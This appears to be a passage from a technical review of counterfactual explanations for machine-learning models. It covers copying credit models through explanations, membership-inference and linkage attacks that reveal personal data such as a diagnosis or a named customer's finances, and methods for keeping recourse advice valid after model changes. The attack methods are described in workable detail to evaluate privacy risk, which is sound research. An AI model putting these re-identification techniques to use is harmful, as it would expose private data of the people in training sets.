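Someone with a copy of a credit model, like someone with a copy of a malware detector, can experiment on it without the owner noticing. She can look for the easiest way to get approved, even if that means gaming the model, and then submit one application that looks ordinary. A copy would also save competitors the cost of collecting data and training their own model. Wang and colleagues add that a copy can help an attacker find adversarial examples or infer personal information about the people in the training data.

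Overall fidelity is an imperfect measure of these risks. A competitor may be satisfied with a copy that agrees with the original for 93% of customers, but someone planning a single application needs the copy to be right about that application. She is likely to choose one near the decision boundary, where she could be refused if the copy misplaces the boundary even slightly.

In medicine, a competitor could copy a hospital's diagnostic model, or someone could use a copy to find changes to a patient's record that would produce a diagnosis an insurer pays for. Wang and colleagues name health centres as possible targets but didn't test a medical model. The closest evidence in *SoK* is an attack that copied a logistic regression for breast cancer with 100 queries, but it used feature-importance scores instead of counterfactuals. All the extraction attacks in the review that use counterfactuals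 are on tabular data, so they provide little evidence about models that read scans.

These studies also tested models that the researchers had trained themselves, mostly on public data, and let the attacker submit hundreds or thousands of records. A bank's model would be much harder to copy if the bank explained decisions only after a full application with identity checks than if it offered an open eligibility checker.

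But refused applicants could pool their letters to copy the model, and this needn't be an attack. Applying for a credit card can lower a person's credit score, so Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that people could use a copy built from shared explanations to estimate their chances before they apply. A regulator could also use a copy to look for counterfactuals that a lender chose not to show.

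## Inferring personal data from counterfactuals

Copying a credit model mainly harms the lender, but counterfactuals can also reveal information about the people whose records were used to train a model. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its registry of HIV patients to predict who will miss appointments. An employer who arranged a man's medical check may already know his age, weight and blood pressure. If she can work out that his record was in the training data, she also learns that he has HIV.

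The harm from membership inference depends on what the people in the data have in common. Membership in a bank's training data may reveal only that someone once applied for a loan there, but membership in a disease registry reveals a diagnosis. Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) add in *Explanations Leak* that such leaks make the model itself more likely to count as personal data under the GDPR.

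### Why distance can reveal membership

Models usually fit their training records better than new ones, partly because training tends to push the decision boundary away from those records. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, used this to infer, from the distance between a person's record and its counterfactual, whether the model was trained on that record.

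The nearest-neighbour model from the poisoning example illustrates the effect. Its training data had a refused applicant with savings of 0 and an approved one with savings of 4, so its boundary is at 2, and a woman with savings of 1.5 is 0.5 away from approval. If the training data also contained her own record, labelled as refused, the boundary would be halfway between 1.5 and 4, at 2.75, and her counterfactual would be 1.25 away.

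The simplest attack labels a person as a member if

d(*x*, *x′*) ≥ τ

where d is the distance between her record *x* and her counterfactual *x′*, and τ (tau) is a threshold. The attacker needs the person's record and one counterfactual for it. She doesn't need to know the correct label or how confident the model is, which ordinary membership attacks rely on.

But people can be far from the boundary for other reasons. In the example, a woman with savings of 0.5 who isn't in the training data is 1.5 away from approval, farther than the member with savings of 1.5. Any threshold low enough to flag the member would also flag her.

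A better attack compares each distance with what would be normal for that person. In principle, it uses the likelihood ratio

Λ = P(d(*x*, *x′*) | *x* was in the training data) / P(d(*x*, *x′*) | *x* was not in the training data)

A large ratio is evidence that the person's record was in the training data. To estimate the probabilities in the ratio, the attacker trains shadow models, which imitate the target model, on similar data. Estimating the numerator would require training new shadow models for every person she tests, with that person's record included. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore estimate only the denominator, using shadow models trained without the person's record, which the attacker can reuse for everyone.

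Each shadow model gives a counterfactual distance for the person, and the attacker fits a bell curve to the logarithms of these distances. Suppose the distances for the woman with savings of 1.5 have a median of 0.5, and the standard deviation of their logarithms is 0.25. If she weren't a member, there would be a 1% chance of a distance above 0.89. Her actual distance is 1.25, so the attack labels her as a member. For the woman with savings of 0.5, the shadow models would give distances of around 1.5, so her distance of 1.5 wouldn't be unusual.

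### Results on real records

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the attacks on neural networks trained on 5,000 records each, and gave the attacker another 5,000 records for shadow models. They used the Adult census data, the home equity loan data (HELOC), and records of diabetic patients from 130 US hospitals. On the hospital data, the model predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days.

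The table gives two results for the likelihood-ratio attack. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The percentage is the share of members the attack finds when it wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members, compared with 1% for guessing.

| Data set | Wachter's method | Random search | C-CHVAE |
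|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.499; 1.6% | 0.510; 1.0% | 0.507; 1.3% |
| HELOC | 0.583; 1.4% | 0.503; 3.7% | 0.679; 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.505; 1.1% | 0.505; 1.6% | no counterfactuals found |

The paper concludes that counterfactuals leak a substantial amount of private information. This is a fair description of the best HELOC results, but the results are close to chance for Adult and for Diabetes, the one data set here in which membership would reveal a diagnosis. The table gives no margins of error. Huang, Swoopes and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models*, repeated both attacks on logistic regression and also had minimal success on Adult.

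Even the best result means different things depending on what the attacker already knows. With C-CHVAE on HELOC, the attack found 5.13% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, so being labelled as a member multiplies a person's odds of membership by about five. Suppose the attacker tests 10,000 people:

| Members among the 10,000 | Members labelled correctly | Non-members labelled wrongly | Share of labels that are right |
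|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 257 | 50 | 84% |
| 100 | 5 | 99 | 5% |

An attacker who searches a whole town for people in a disease registry would therefore be wrong about nearly everyone she labels as a member. The employer is more dangerous if she already has reason to suspect the man, such as having seen him enter the clinic. If she thought there was a 50% chance that he was in the registry, a positive result would raise it to 84%. A negative result would barely change her estimate, because the attack misses about 95% of members.

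The attacks worked better on artificial data with many features. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 5,000 artificial records with between 100 and 7,000 features, and members' counterfactuals became easier to distinguish from other people's as the number of features grew. In some of these tests, the likelihood-ratio attack outperformed attacks that use the correct labels and the model's errors.

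However, these models were probably too inaccurate to use. Huang and colleagues, who generated artificial data in the same way, found that a logistic regression with 7,000 features was 100% accurate on its training records but only 52% accurate on new ones, so it had done little more than memorise its training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that larger neural networks were more vulnerable with 150 features but not with 50. The number of features can't be the only cause, since HELOC has 23 features and was more vulnerable than Diabetes, which has 42.

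### Adding counterfactuals to predictions

Many services return the model's confidence in each class, which can by itself reveal whether a record was in the training data. Ezzeddine and colleagues compared attacks on such a service with and without counterfactuals, which comes close to measuring how much extra information the counterfactuals leak. They tested two models. One used 14,980 brain-activity (EEG) readings to predict whether a person's eyes were open, and the other used 20,000 records of Wi-Fi signals, with 529 features each, to predict which building the signals came from.

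The attacker submits her own records to the service and uses the answers to train shadow models. She knows which records trained each shadow model, so she can train another classifier to tell from a model's outputs whether a record was in its training data. She then applies this classifier to the target model's outputs.

The counterfactuals came from NICE, a method that finds the nearest real record with a different decision and copies its values into the person's record until the decision changes. These counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy on the EEG data from 58% to 77%.

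The increase is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report what share of the tested records were members. If more than 77% were, an attacker who labelled everyone a member would have done better. The attack's precision, normally the share of people labelled as members who really are members, rose only from 70% to 71%.

Ezzeddine and colleagues then trained the models with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what is released. A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stricter limit. The table gives accuracy in percent:

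| Data and measure | ε = 10 | ε = 5 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, attack without counterfactuals | 57 | 38 | 27 | 26 |
| EEG, attack with counterfactuals | 68 | 74 | 79 | 43 |
| EEG, model's own predictions | 90 | 88 | 87 | 82 |
| Wi-Fi, attack without counterfactuals | 65 | 61 | 44 | 37 |
| Wi-Fi, attack with counterfactuals | 70 | 74 | 70 | 48 |
| Wi-Fi, model's own predictions | 86 | 81 | 75 | 40 |

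With counterfactuals, the attack on the EEG model at ε = 3 was slightly more accurate than the attack on the unprotected model. The paper concludes that counterfactuals can substantially undermine the protection of differential privacy. But the guarantee covered only the model's training. It did not cover the explanations, which NICE built from the real training records, so the service still released information from those records.

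The low figures aren't good evidence of privacy either. Membership is a yes-or-no question, so an attacker who is right 26% of the time could be right 74% of the time if she knew to reverse her answers.

Ezzeddine and colleagues also tried active learning, which trains the model on only the most informative records and so exposes fewer people. On the EEG data, active learning used about 77% of the available records, but counterfactuals still raised the attack's accuracy from 50% to 72%. When the team selected records this way and then trained with differential privacy at ε = 10, counterfactuals raised the share of members the attack identified from 44% to 91%. The attack's overall accuracy was only 71%, so if half the tested records were members, it also labelled about 49% of non-members as members.

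With the same combined defence on the Wi-Fi data, counterfactuals made the attack more accurate at three of the four privacy levels but less accurate at ε = 5, where accuracy fell from 58% to 48%.

### Attacks without access to the model

To use the distance attack, an attacker has to submit the target's record or obtain the explanation the target received. A lender can make this difficult by checking identities. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, tested an attacker who never contacts the model. She has only counterfactuals given to other people, a reference sample of 500 records from the same population, and the records of the people she wants to test.

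Their idea was to treat the counterfactuals as synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones. Researchers already had attacks for finding out which real records a synthetic data set came from. Many of them look for people whose records are suspiciously close to the artificial ones. One of these attacks, DOMIAS, scores a person's record *x* by

p_G(*x*) / p_R(*x*)

where p_G is the density of the released records around *x* and p_R is the density of real records there. Dividing by p_R matters because an ordinary person's record is close to many others, whether or not she was in the training data. If the released records are three times as dense as expected around her record, her score is 3.

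Babaei and colleagues combined the scores from six kinds of attack, because the attacker doesn't know which will work best. Some measure distances or densities, one tests whether adding the person to the reference sample makes the counterfactuals more likely, and another uses a classifier trained to distinguish counterfactuals from reference records.

They tested four types of counterfactual. DiCE's gradient version and Wachter's method alter the applicant's record, NICE mixes it with a real record, and DiCE's tree version returns an actual training record. The data were COMPAS, HELOC, Adult and ACS Income, a newer census data set with 199,665 records after cleaning. The table gives the AUC and the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over five runs:

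| Data set | Wachter's method | DiCE, gradient | NICE | DiCE, real records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.694; 2.9% | 0.602; 1.9% | 0.615; 1.1% | 0.624; 1.2% |
| HELOC | 0.495; 0.9% | 0.491; 0.9% | 0.515; 1.9% | 0.534; 4.7% |
| Adult | 0.513; 0.7% | 0.512; 1.1% | 0.514; 1.7% | 0.509; 3.1% |
| ACS Income | 0.513; 1.3% | 0.505; 1.8% | 0.511; 1.5% | 0.510; 1.7% |

Babaei and colleagues conclude that realistic counterfactuals are more vulnerable. The results for HELOC and Adult support this, since the attack found the most training-set members when the counterfactuals were real records. But the highest AUC in the table is for Wachter's method on COMPAS, even though its counterfactuals never exactly matched a training record.

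The way Babaei and colleagues chose the non-members may explain part of the COMPAS result. The data have only eight features, so many defendants have identical records. The researchers excluded any non-member whose record matched a training record, which would tend to leave non-members with unusual records. An attack could then score well by labelling people with common records as members, even if the counterfactuals revealed nothing about who was in the training data.

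They also ran the distance attack, whose attacker can query the model, and their combined attack had a higher AUC in 15 of 16 comparisons. However, the distance attack did worse than guessing in 12 of them, possibly because its rule was reversed. The paper describes unusually distant counterfactuals as evidence that someone is not a member, which is the opposite of the intended rule. The original paper by Pawelczyk and colleagues has the same reversal in its printed algorithm but gives the correct rule in its text. If the code also reverses the rule, correcting it would raise the distance attack's AUC on HELOC from 0.47–0.48 to 0.52–0.53.

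The attack on COMPAS used 1,443 counterfactuals, and Babaei and colleagues found that 500 to 1,000 were enough for the smaller data sets. For Adult and ACS Income, the attack worked best with 5,000 to 10,000. Few individuals could collect that many, but a company might publish them for research, or refused applicants might pool the counterfactuals in their letters. The applicants would then share information about the lender's earlier customers as well as themselves.

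### Matching a counterfactual to a named person

Membership inference requires the attacker to already know someone's record. But if a counterfactual is a real person's record, the attacker can learn new information about that person from it without any statistical analysis. *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) calls this an explanation linkage attack.

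Removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity, because other details, known as quasi-identifiers, can identify a person in combination. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) cites an estimate that gender, date of birth and ZIP code are enough to identify 87% of Americans.

Suppose a lender refuses a woman and shows her the most similar customer it approved. She compares that record with a local club's membership list:

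| Source | Name | Sex | Age | District | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | not given | F | 46 | 12 | £38,000 | 1 |
| Club list | Ana Reyes | F | 46 | 12 | not given | not given |
| Club list | Maria Holt | F | 51 | 12 | not given | not given |
| Club list | Tom Birch | M | 46 | 12 | not given | not given |

Only Ana matches, so the applicant has good reason to think that Ana borrowed from this lender, earned £38,000 and missed a payment. The applicant could be wrong, because the customer may be another 46-year-old woman in the district who doesn't belong to the club. If the list covered everyone in the district and two women matched, then without further information each would have a 50% chance of being the customer.

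Leaving the quasi-identifiers out of the letter may not protect the approved customer whose record it draws on. Suppose the lender searches only among customers of the applicant's sex, age and district, because she can't easily change these details. The letter then needs to mention only income and missed payments. But an applicant who knows how the lender searches can infer that the approved customer shares these details with her, and can look for a neighbour of her age.

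Ana didn't ask for an explanation, and the lender may never tell her that it used her record in someone else's. *SoK*, the 2026 review by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, recommends that privacy studies separately identify the person who makes the query, the person whose data are at stake and the attacker. Here the applicant both makes the query and is the attacker, while the data are Ana's, so checking the applicant's identity would not protect her.

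### How realism increases exposure

FACE carries the same risk, and a lender that shows an applicant its whole path of real records could expose several customers at once.

Methods that only borrow from real records can also reproduce them. NICE stops copying values as soon as the decision changes, but by then it may have copied every value that differs. Babaei and colleagues counted how many training records exactly matched each counterfactual:

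| Data set | NICE | DiCE, real records |
|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| ACS Income | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| Adult | 0.76 | 1.22 |
| COMPAS | 3.02 | 3.45 |

Counterfactuals from DiCE's gradient version and Wachter's method almost never matched a training record. More matches don't necessarily mean a greater privacy risk, because a COMPAS record shared by three people doesn't identify any one of them. A single match on HELOC could reveal more, since a combination of 23 financial details is more likely to be unique.

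Generative methods aren't designed to return anyone's record, but a generative model can memorise one. Suppose the training data include only one fishing boat owner, who has no regular salary and £212,000 in savings. If the model has learned her record almost exactly, a counterfactual given to another boat owner might show the same savings figure. In a small port, that owner could recognise whose savings they are.

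Pawelczyk and colleagues got their strongest result with C-CHVAE on HELOC, but it may come from a weaker form of memorisation. They had to reverse the attack, labelling people as members when their counterfactuals were unusually close. The original rule would have given an AUC of about 0.32 instead of 0.68. They suggest that generative models tend to produce records closer to their training data than to other real records, and that this sometimes outweighs the effect of training on the decision boundary.

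An attacker could learn which rule to use by testing on her own shadow models. But the experiment didn't test whether C-CHVAE reproduced whole records, and Babaei and colleagues didn't include a generative method. The evidence suggests that generators can reveal membership, but doesn't show how often their counterfactuals would identify a particular customer.

Dissanayake and Dutta found that C-CHVAE made a model harder to copy. A lender that chose it for this reason might be protecting its model while putting the privacy of the people whose records trained it at greater risk.

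## Making counterfactuals stable and checking them

A counterfactual can stop working even if nobody has manipulated, gamed or copied the model, because the model may change before the applicant can act on it. Suppose the lender tells the applicant at (0, 0) to reach (1.2, 1.6), where 3*a* + 4*b* equals 10, the approval threshold. While she spends months saving, the lender retrains its model and the threshold rises to 11. When she reaches (1.2, 1.6), the lender refuses her again.

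If the letter had recommended (1.32, 1.76), she would have scored 11 and got the loan. That point is 2.2 units away instead of 2, so following the safer advice takes 10% more effort.

### Four changes that can invalidate advice

Apart from retraining, the advice may fail because the applicant's circumstances change for unrelated reasons, she carries it out imprecisely, or the lender switches to a different model that is just as accurate. For example, suppose income and savings are equal in every record the lender has. The rule 7*a* ≥ 10, which ignores savings, then gives the same decision as the current rule on every record, so the lender can't tell from the data which rule is better.

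The table shows how three pieces of advice fare when one thing changes at a time:

| What changes | (1.2, 1.6), distance 2 | (1.32, 1.76), distance 2.2 | (1.58, 1.58), distance 2.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining raises the threshold to 11 | refused | approved | approved |
| Her savings drop by 0.2 for another reason | refused | approved | approved |
| She falls 0.2 short on both income and savings | refused | refused | refused |
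| The lender switches to the income-only rule | refused | refused | approved |

The advice (1.58, 1.58) still works after the switch because it resembles the lender's past customers, and the two rules give the same decisions for such people. But resembling real cases does not guarantee that advice will keep working. Both rules approve an applicant at (1.43, 1.43), and she would be rejected if the threshold rose to 11.

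Researchers also use "robustness" to mean that similar people get similar advice. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) measures this by the expected distance between a person's counterfactual and the one for a slightly altered copy of her record. The lender's Euclidean-nearest counterfactual, (1.2, 1.6), fails every test in the table but does well on this measure, because moving the applicant by 0.1 moves her counterfactual by at most 0.1.

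### Preparing for the worst retrained model

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced ROAR, which they believe was the first method to generate recourse that survives retraining. It looks for the *x′* that minimises

max_δ ℓ(f_δ(*x′*), *y′*) + λ · d(*x*, *x′*)

Here δ is a possible change to the model's parameters, f_δ is the changed model, and ℓ measures how far its output is from the wanted decision. The maximum covers every change in a chosen set Δ, such as all those that move each parameter by at most 0.1. The search alternates between finding the change that makes ℓ largest for the current candidate and adjusting the candidate to do better under that change.

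If only the lender's threshold can change, and it can rise by at most 1, the worst case is always a threshold of 11, and the nearest point that meets it is (1.32, 1.76). If the weights can change too, the worst case depends on the candidate, so the search has to alternate between finding a candidate and finding its worst case.

ROAR assumes that retraining changes the model only slightly. For a neural network, it also replaces the model with a linear approximation around the applicant.

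Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on three kinds of data change: corrections to the German Credit data, later loans to small businesses, and students from a second school. They generated advice with a model trained on the original data and checked it against one trained on the changed data. They used Manhattan distance to measure how much a person would have to change to follow the advice.

| Change and model | Wachter's method: cost | Wachter's method: still valid | ROAR: cost | ROAR: still valid |
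|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected data, logistic regression | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 94% |
| Corrected data, neural network | 0.55 | 47% | 1.83 | 72% |
| Later loans, logistic regression | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Later loans, neural network | 3.78 | 52% | 4.90 | 97% |
| Second school, logistic regression | 8.37 | 29% | 10.88 | 67% |
| Second school, neural network | 10.09 | 48% | 21.05 | 97% |

In every case, ROAR's advice was more likely to still work after the model changed. The cost tripled on German Credit and doubled for the neural network trained on the student data, although the paper says ROAR doesn't substantially increase it. For the German Credit network, 22% of ROAR's advice didn't work even before the model changed, probably because the linear approximation was poor.

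The paper also proves an upper limit on the extra distance, but the limit is too loose to be useful. At 95% confidence, one of its terms is already 1.2 times the largest distance between any two people.

*Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) seeks optimal solutions to ROAR's formulation and compares its algorithms with ROAR and with RBR, a method designed for shifts in the data. For the fourth risk in the table, it also describes an approach that approximates the set of equally accurate models with an ellipsoid and finds advice that is provably robust across that set.

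### Allowing for changes in the applicant

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, consider changes in the applicant rather than in the model. In their example, an applicant saves the amount the bank recommended, but her working hours fall slightly in the meantime and the model still predicts that she will default. They call advice adversarially robust if it works for everyone within distance ε of the applicant's reported record.

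They prove that, under mild conditions, the lowest-cost advice is never robust in this sense, however small ε is. Such advice leaves the applicant at the decision boundary, where some tiny change can always push her back across.

For a linear model, the solution is to generate ordinary advice for a stricter threshold. The threshold has to rise by ε times the length of the weight vector. The lender's weights are 3 and 4, so the length is 5. With ε = 0.2, the threshold rises from 10 to 11, and the advice is again (1.32, 1.76).

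The margin also has to account for side effects. In the earlier example, each extra unit of income leads the applicant to save half a unit more. A loss of income therefore reduces her savings too, so a change of size 0.2 can lower her score by 1.28 instead of 1. If she acts only on her income, she has to raise it by 2.26 instead of 2.

Wording the advice as "have savings of 1.76" instead of "save 1.76 more" protects her if she loses some of her existing savings, because she can see that she needs to replace them. It can't protect her against changes in features that the letter doesn't mention.

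Robust advice may not exist, even when everybody has ordinary recourse. Suppose a model approved only incomes between £31,000 and £32,000. Anyone could aim for that range, but nobody could be sure of staying in it if their income might rise or fall by £600. In the earlier example, where the model also approves incomes above £50,000, requiring robustness helps because it rules out the stray pocket. Advice that allows for a £600 change would recommend an income above £50,600.

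Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested ordinary advice on five data sets. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack to find the smallest change in a person's record that would make the advice fail. Changes of a millionth to a hundredth of a standard deviation were enough. For age in the Adult data, a hundredth of a standard deviation is about seven weeks.

The robust advice for logistic regression withstood the attack at every level tested, without going further than necessary. For neural networks, it withstood small changes, but some of it failed under changes of 0.1 or 0.5 standard deviations. The method offers no guarantee for neural networks because its search for the worst change can stop at a local optimum.

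Training the model to rely more on features that people can change, and to behave almost linearly near the data, made robust advice available to many more people. Accuracy fell by at most 3%, with no loss on three of the five data sets. This approach moves some of the burden of robustness from the applicant to the lender.

*Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) tested whether ROAR and this method, which it calls ARAR, also protect people who carry out advice imprecisely. With linear models, nearly all of the advice remained valid, but the changes it required were larger than those from the paper's own method, by up to 10 times for ARAR and up to 30 times for ROAR. ARAR changed every feature, and ROAR changed at least half of them. With a neural network, the average change ROAR recommended could exceed the distance between the two most dissimilar people in the data.

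### Certifying advice against a range of models

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2022), in *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, developed a test that can prove advice will remain valid under a set of model changes. The tester chooses a limit δ on how much any parameter can change and replaces each parameter with the interval of values it could take. The test then calculates the range of outputs for the counterfactual. If every output in that range gives the promised decision, the test certifies the advice.

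If δ = 0.1 for the lender, the weights can fall to 2.9 and 3.9, and the threshold can rise to 10.1. The lowest possible score is 9.72 at (1.2, 1.6), so that advice fails, and 10.69 at (1.32, 1.76), which passes. The nearest certified point is about 2.08 units from the applicant, only 4% farther than the ordinary counterfactual.

The certificate covers every model within the limit, so it holds even if the owner deliberately picks new parameters to invalidate the advice. An auditor who can see the old and new parameters can check whether the owner stayed within the limit.

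Choosing the limit δ is harder. In *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) suggest measuring how far the parameters move when the lender updates its model with a little new data. If the lender retrains from scratch, the parameters can move by any amount. The lender can then increase δ until all the advice for a test group still works on several retrained models, but the certificate no longer guarantees anything about the next retrained model.

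The 2024 paper compares eleven methods on small neural networks. The table gives results for seven of them. For the two certified methods, δ was chosen by this trial-and-error procedure. "Still valid" is the average over 15 retrained networks. An outlier score near 1 means the counterfactual is in a region with many real records, and higher scores mean it is more isolated.

| Method | HELOC: still valid | HELOC: cost | HELOC: outlier score | Adult: still valid | Adult: cost | Adult: outlier score |
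|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact nearest counterfactual | 22% | 0.014 | 1.40 | 49% | 0.009 | 1.41 |
| Nearest real record | 36% | 0.053 | 1.05 | 76% | 0.032 | 1.34 |
| RBR | 59% | 0.038 | 1.08 | 90% | 0.025 | 1.33 |
| ROAR | 100% | 0.454 | 6.94 | 100% | 0.877 | 12.5 |
| ST-CE, a heuristic that picks real records | 100% | 0.078 | 1.04 | 99% | 0.046 | 1.27 |
| Exact search with certificate | 100% | 0.031 | 1.94 | 100% | 0.021 | 1.65 |
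| Real record with certificate | 100% | 0.083 | 1.04 | 100% | 0.057 | 1.32 |

Across the paper's four data sets, adding the certificate to the exact search produced counterfactuals that required changes 1.4 to 2.3 times as large. With a larger δ, enough to cover an update on 10% of the new data, the changes were 2 to 5.7 times as large as those for the ordinary counterfactual. The heuristic did about as well as certified real records and required slightly smaller changes, so the main advantage of the certificate is that it proves the counterfactual is stable.

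The proof also takes computing time. With the larger δ, finding certified real records for 20 people in HELOC took about 11 minutes, even though the networks had only two hidden layers of 6 to 20 neurons each.

ROAR's results varied widely between studies. In the 2022 paper by Jiang and colleagues, between 14% and 78% of its advice survived retraining, compared with at least 99% in the 2024 paper. The two papers used mostly different data sets, and the later one used an implementation that allowed more thorough tuning. A lender therefore has to test a robust method on its own model instead of relying on a published survival rate.

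*Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* builds plausibility into a method with formal guarantees. In the paper's comparison with six other methods on four data sets, this method had the best results for both robustness and plausibility.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, argue that a limit on parameter changes is the wrong starting point, because networks with very different parameters can make almost the same decisions. They treat the retrained model as random and assume that its expected score at every point equals the old model's, and that its scores vary little where there are real data.

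To judge a counterfactual *x′*, they sample *k* points *xᵢ* around it and calculate its stability:

R(*x′*) = average of [f(*xᵢ*) − γ · ‖*x′* − *xᵢ*‖]

Here f is the old model's score, from 0 to 1, and γ is the most that any of the models' scores can change per unit of distance. Stability is high when the model is confident about the whole neighbourhood. The new model's score at *x′* is then at least R(*x′*) − ε with a probability of at least

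1 − exp(−*k*ε² / (32γ²σ²))

where σ² is the variance of the sampled points in each feature. (This is a slightly weaker but simpler form of the published bound.) If R(*x′*) − ε is at least 0.5, the advice will probably survive.

This guarantee can be impossible to obtain. Hamman and colleagues used 1,000 samples and a variance of 0.01. With those settings, and with γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee's probability is almost 100%. But with 23 features, the sampled points are on average about 0.47 from the counterfactual, so the guarantee would require their average score to be at least 1.07, and scores can't exceed 1.

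Sampling closer to the counterfactual reduces this deduction, but it makes another assumption harder to meet. The theorem requires the new model's average score over the neighbourhood to differ from the old model's by less than half of ε. As the neighbourhood shrinks, this comes close to assuming that the two models agree about the counterfactual itself, which is what the lender wants to establish. The theory also does not cover a lender that deliberately raises its threshold, since this lowers the expected score.

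In practice γ is usually unknown, so Hamman and colleagues replace γ · ‖*x′* − *xᵢ*‖ with the difference between the old model's scores at the two points. The published guarantee doesn't cover this version, but this version worked well in their experiments. They trained 50 new networks, changing only the random starting weights. On HELOC, 39% of the nearest counterfactuals remained valid, compared with 98% of those from the new method. Across the three main data sets, 98% to 100% of the new method's counterfactuals remained valid, but they required changes 2.5 to 5.3 times as large as the nearest counterfactuals did.

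These results are also the best evidence here on whether counterfactuals stay valid when a similar model replaces the original. Only 51% of those taken from real HELOC records did, which supports the warning that realistic advice isn't necessarily robust.

*Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) extends the probabilistic guarantee to a broader class of model changes. But no such guarantee can cover every similar model, because Hamman and colleagues prove that for any counterfactual, a model owner can build a model that agrees with the old one almost everywhere but rejects that counterfactual. A certificate prevents this only if the owner must keep the new parameters within the certified limit.

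### Who should pay for stability

A lender could instead promise to honour its advice even if its model changes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object that this could hurt both lender and applicant, because an applicant who has become likely to default may end up bankrupt. This objection is strong if her circumstances have changed, but much weaker if the lender has merely replaced one model with an equally accurate one, since there is then no more reason to trust the new refusal than the old promise.

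When models change mostly at random, a lender could reasonably promise to honor its advice for a limited time, such as six months, instead of giving robust advice. Robust advice makes every applicant do more, including those whose model never changes, while a promise makes the lender bear the cost of its own updates.

### When people follow only part of the advice

*Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhou, 2023) studies applicants who follow part of the advice, reapply, receive new advice, and continue until they are approved. An applicant may be able to pay off only two of the four credit cards listed in the letter, or may hope that a raise of $800 will be enough instead of the $1,000 listed.

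Reapplying early can save effort if the advice includes a safety margin. An applicant aiming for (1.32, 1.76) who reapplies at (1.2, 1.6) gets the loan if the threshold is still 10, after moving 2 units instead of 2.2.

The applicant has to make a larger total change if the second letter recommends a different kind of change from the first. Suppose the lender tells the applicant at (0, 0) to save 2.5 units. She saves 1.25 and reapplies, but the new letter recommends a higher income instead. She now needs 1.67 units of income, for a total of 2.92.

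Zhou proves that this can't happen if the model and distance measure stay the same and the method always returns the nearest counterfactual. The proof covers Manhattan distance, including versions that weight the features. Each step towards the nearest counterfactual reduces the distance to it by at least as much as the distance to any other, so it remains the nearest. The same is true of a method that picks the nearest record from a fixed list.

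Hill-climbing methods offer no such protection, and can lead a person back to where they started. In Zhou's example, a bank approves people with $10,000 in savings and $1,000 of debt, and also people with $40,000 in savings and $4,000 of debt. An applicant has $20,000 in savings and $2,000 of debt, and the search sends her towards the second point. She reapplies halfway there, at $30,000 and $3,000, and the search now sends her towards the first point. Halfway to that point, she has $20,000 in savings and $2,000 of debt again.

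Methods that choose a counterfactual at random have a similar problem. In a simulation with five possible counterfactuals around the applicant, moving halfway to the chosen one each time multiplied the average total cost by ten, and moving a tenth of the way multiplied it by more than 40,000.

The effect was much smaller on real data. Zhou trained random forests on Adult and German Credit and generated advice with three search methods in the DiCE software. On Adult, when people chose at random among 20 counterfactuals, partial steps raised the total effort by up to 80% with some methods. On German Credit, smaller steps reduced the total effort with the same methods, probably because the advice went well past the decision boundary. In most settings, smaller steps increased the number of applications more for disadvantaged groups, such as women. Zhou's totals include only the effort of changing,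 not the time and fees that each extra application may require.

Partial fulfilment also affects the value of robust advice. If the applicant follows the nearest advice and reaches (1.2, 1.6), then finds that the threshold is 11, she needs to go only 0.2 units further, for a total of 2.2, the same as if she had received robust advice first. In this case, robust advice would have saved her a refusal and a delay, but no effort.

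### Checks for operators and auditors

An operator can test an explanation by repeating the search with slightly altered inputs. In a water network, she could add typical sensor noise to the readings and regenerate the event fingerprint. If the largest change moves from one sensor to another, the fingerprint is a poor reason to send a crew to either sensor.

An auditor can repeat the search from several starting points and keep the nearest counterfactual for each person. If 5% of starting points lead to a hidden counterfactual that requires an easier change, 60 random starts have about a 95% chance of finding it.

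Where an exact solver is practical, it makes repeated starts unnecessary. In the 2024 tests by Jiang and colleagues, the solver took about a second to find the nearest counterfactuals for 20 people on each small network. Larger networks would take longer.

Comparing several methods can also reveal a suspicious result, but the distances of their counterfactuals from the original input can differ widely even when nobody has tampered with the model. On COMPAS, the prototype method's counterfactuals for an untampered network were on average more than seven times as far away as the exact solver's. An auditor should therefore first measure the usual gap between methods on ordinary models trained on the same data, then check whether the gap differs between groups of applicants.

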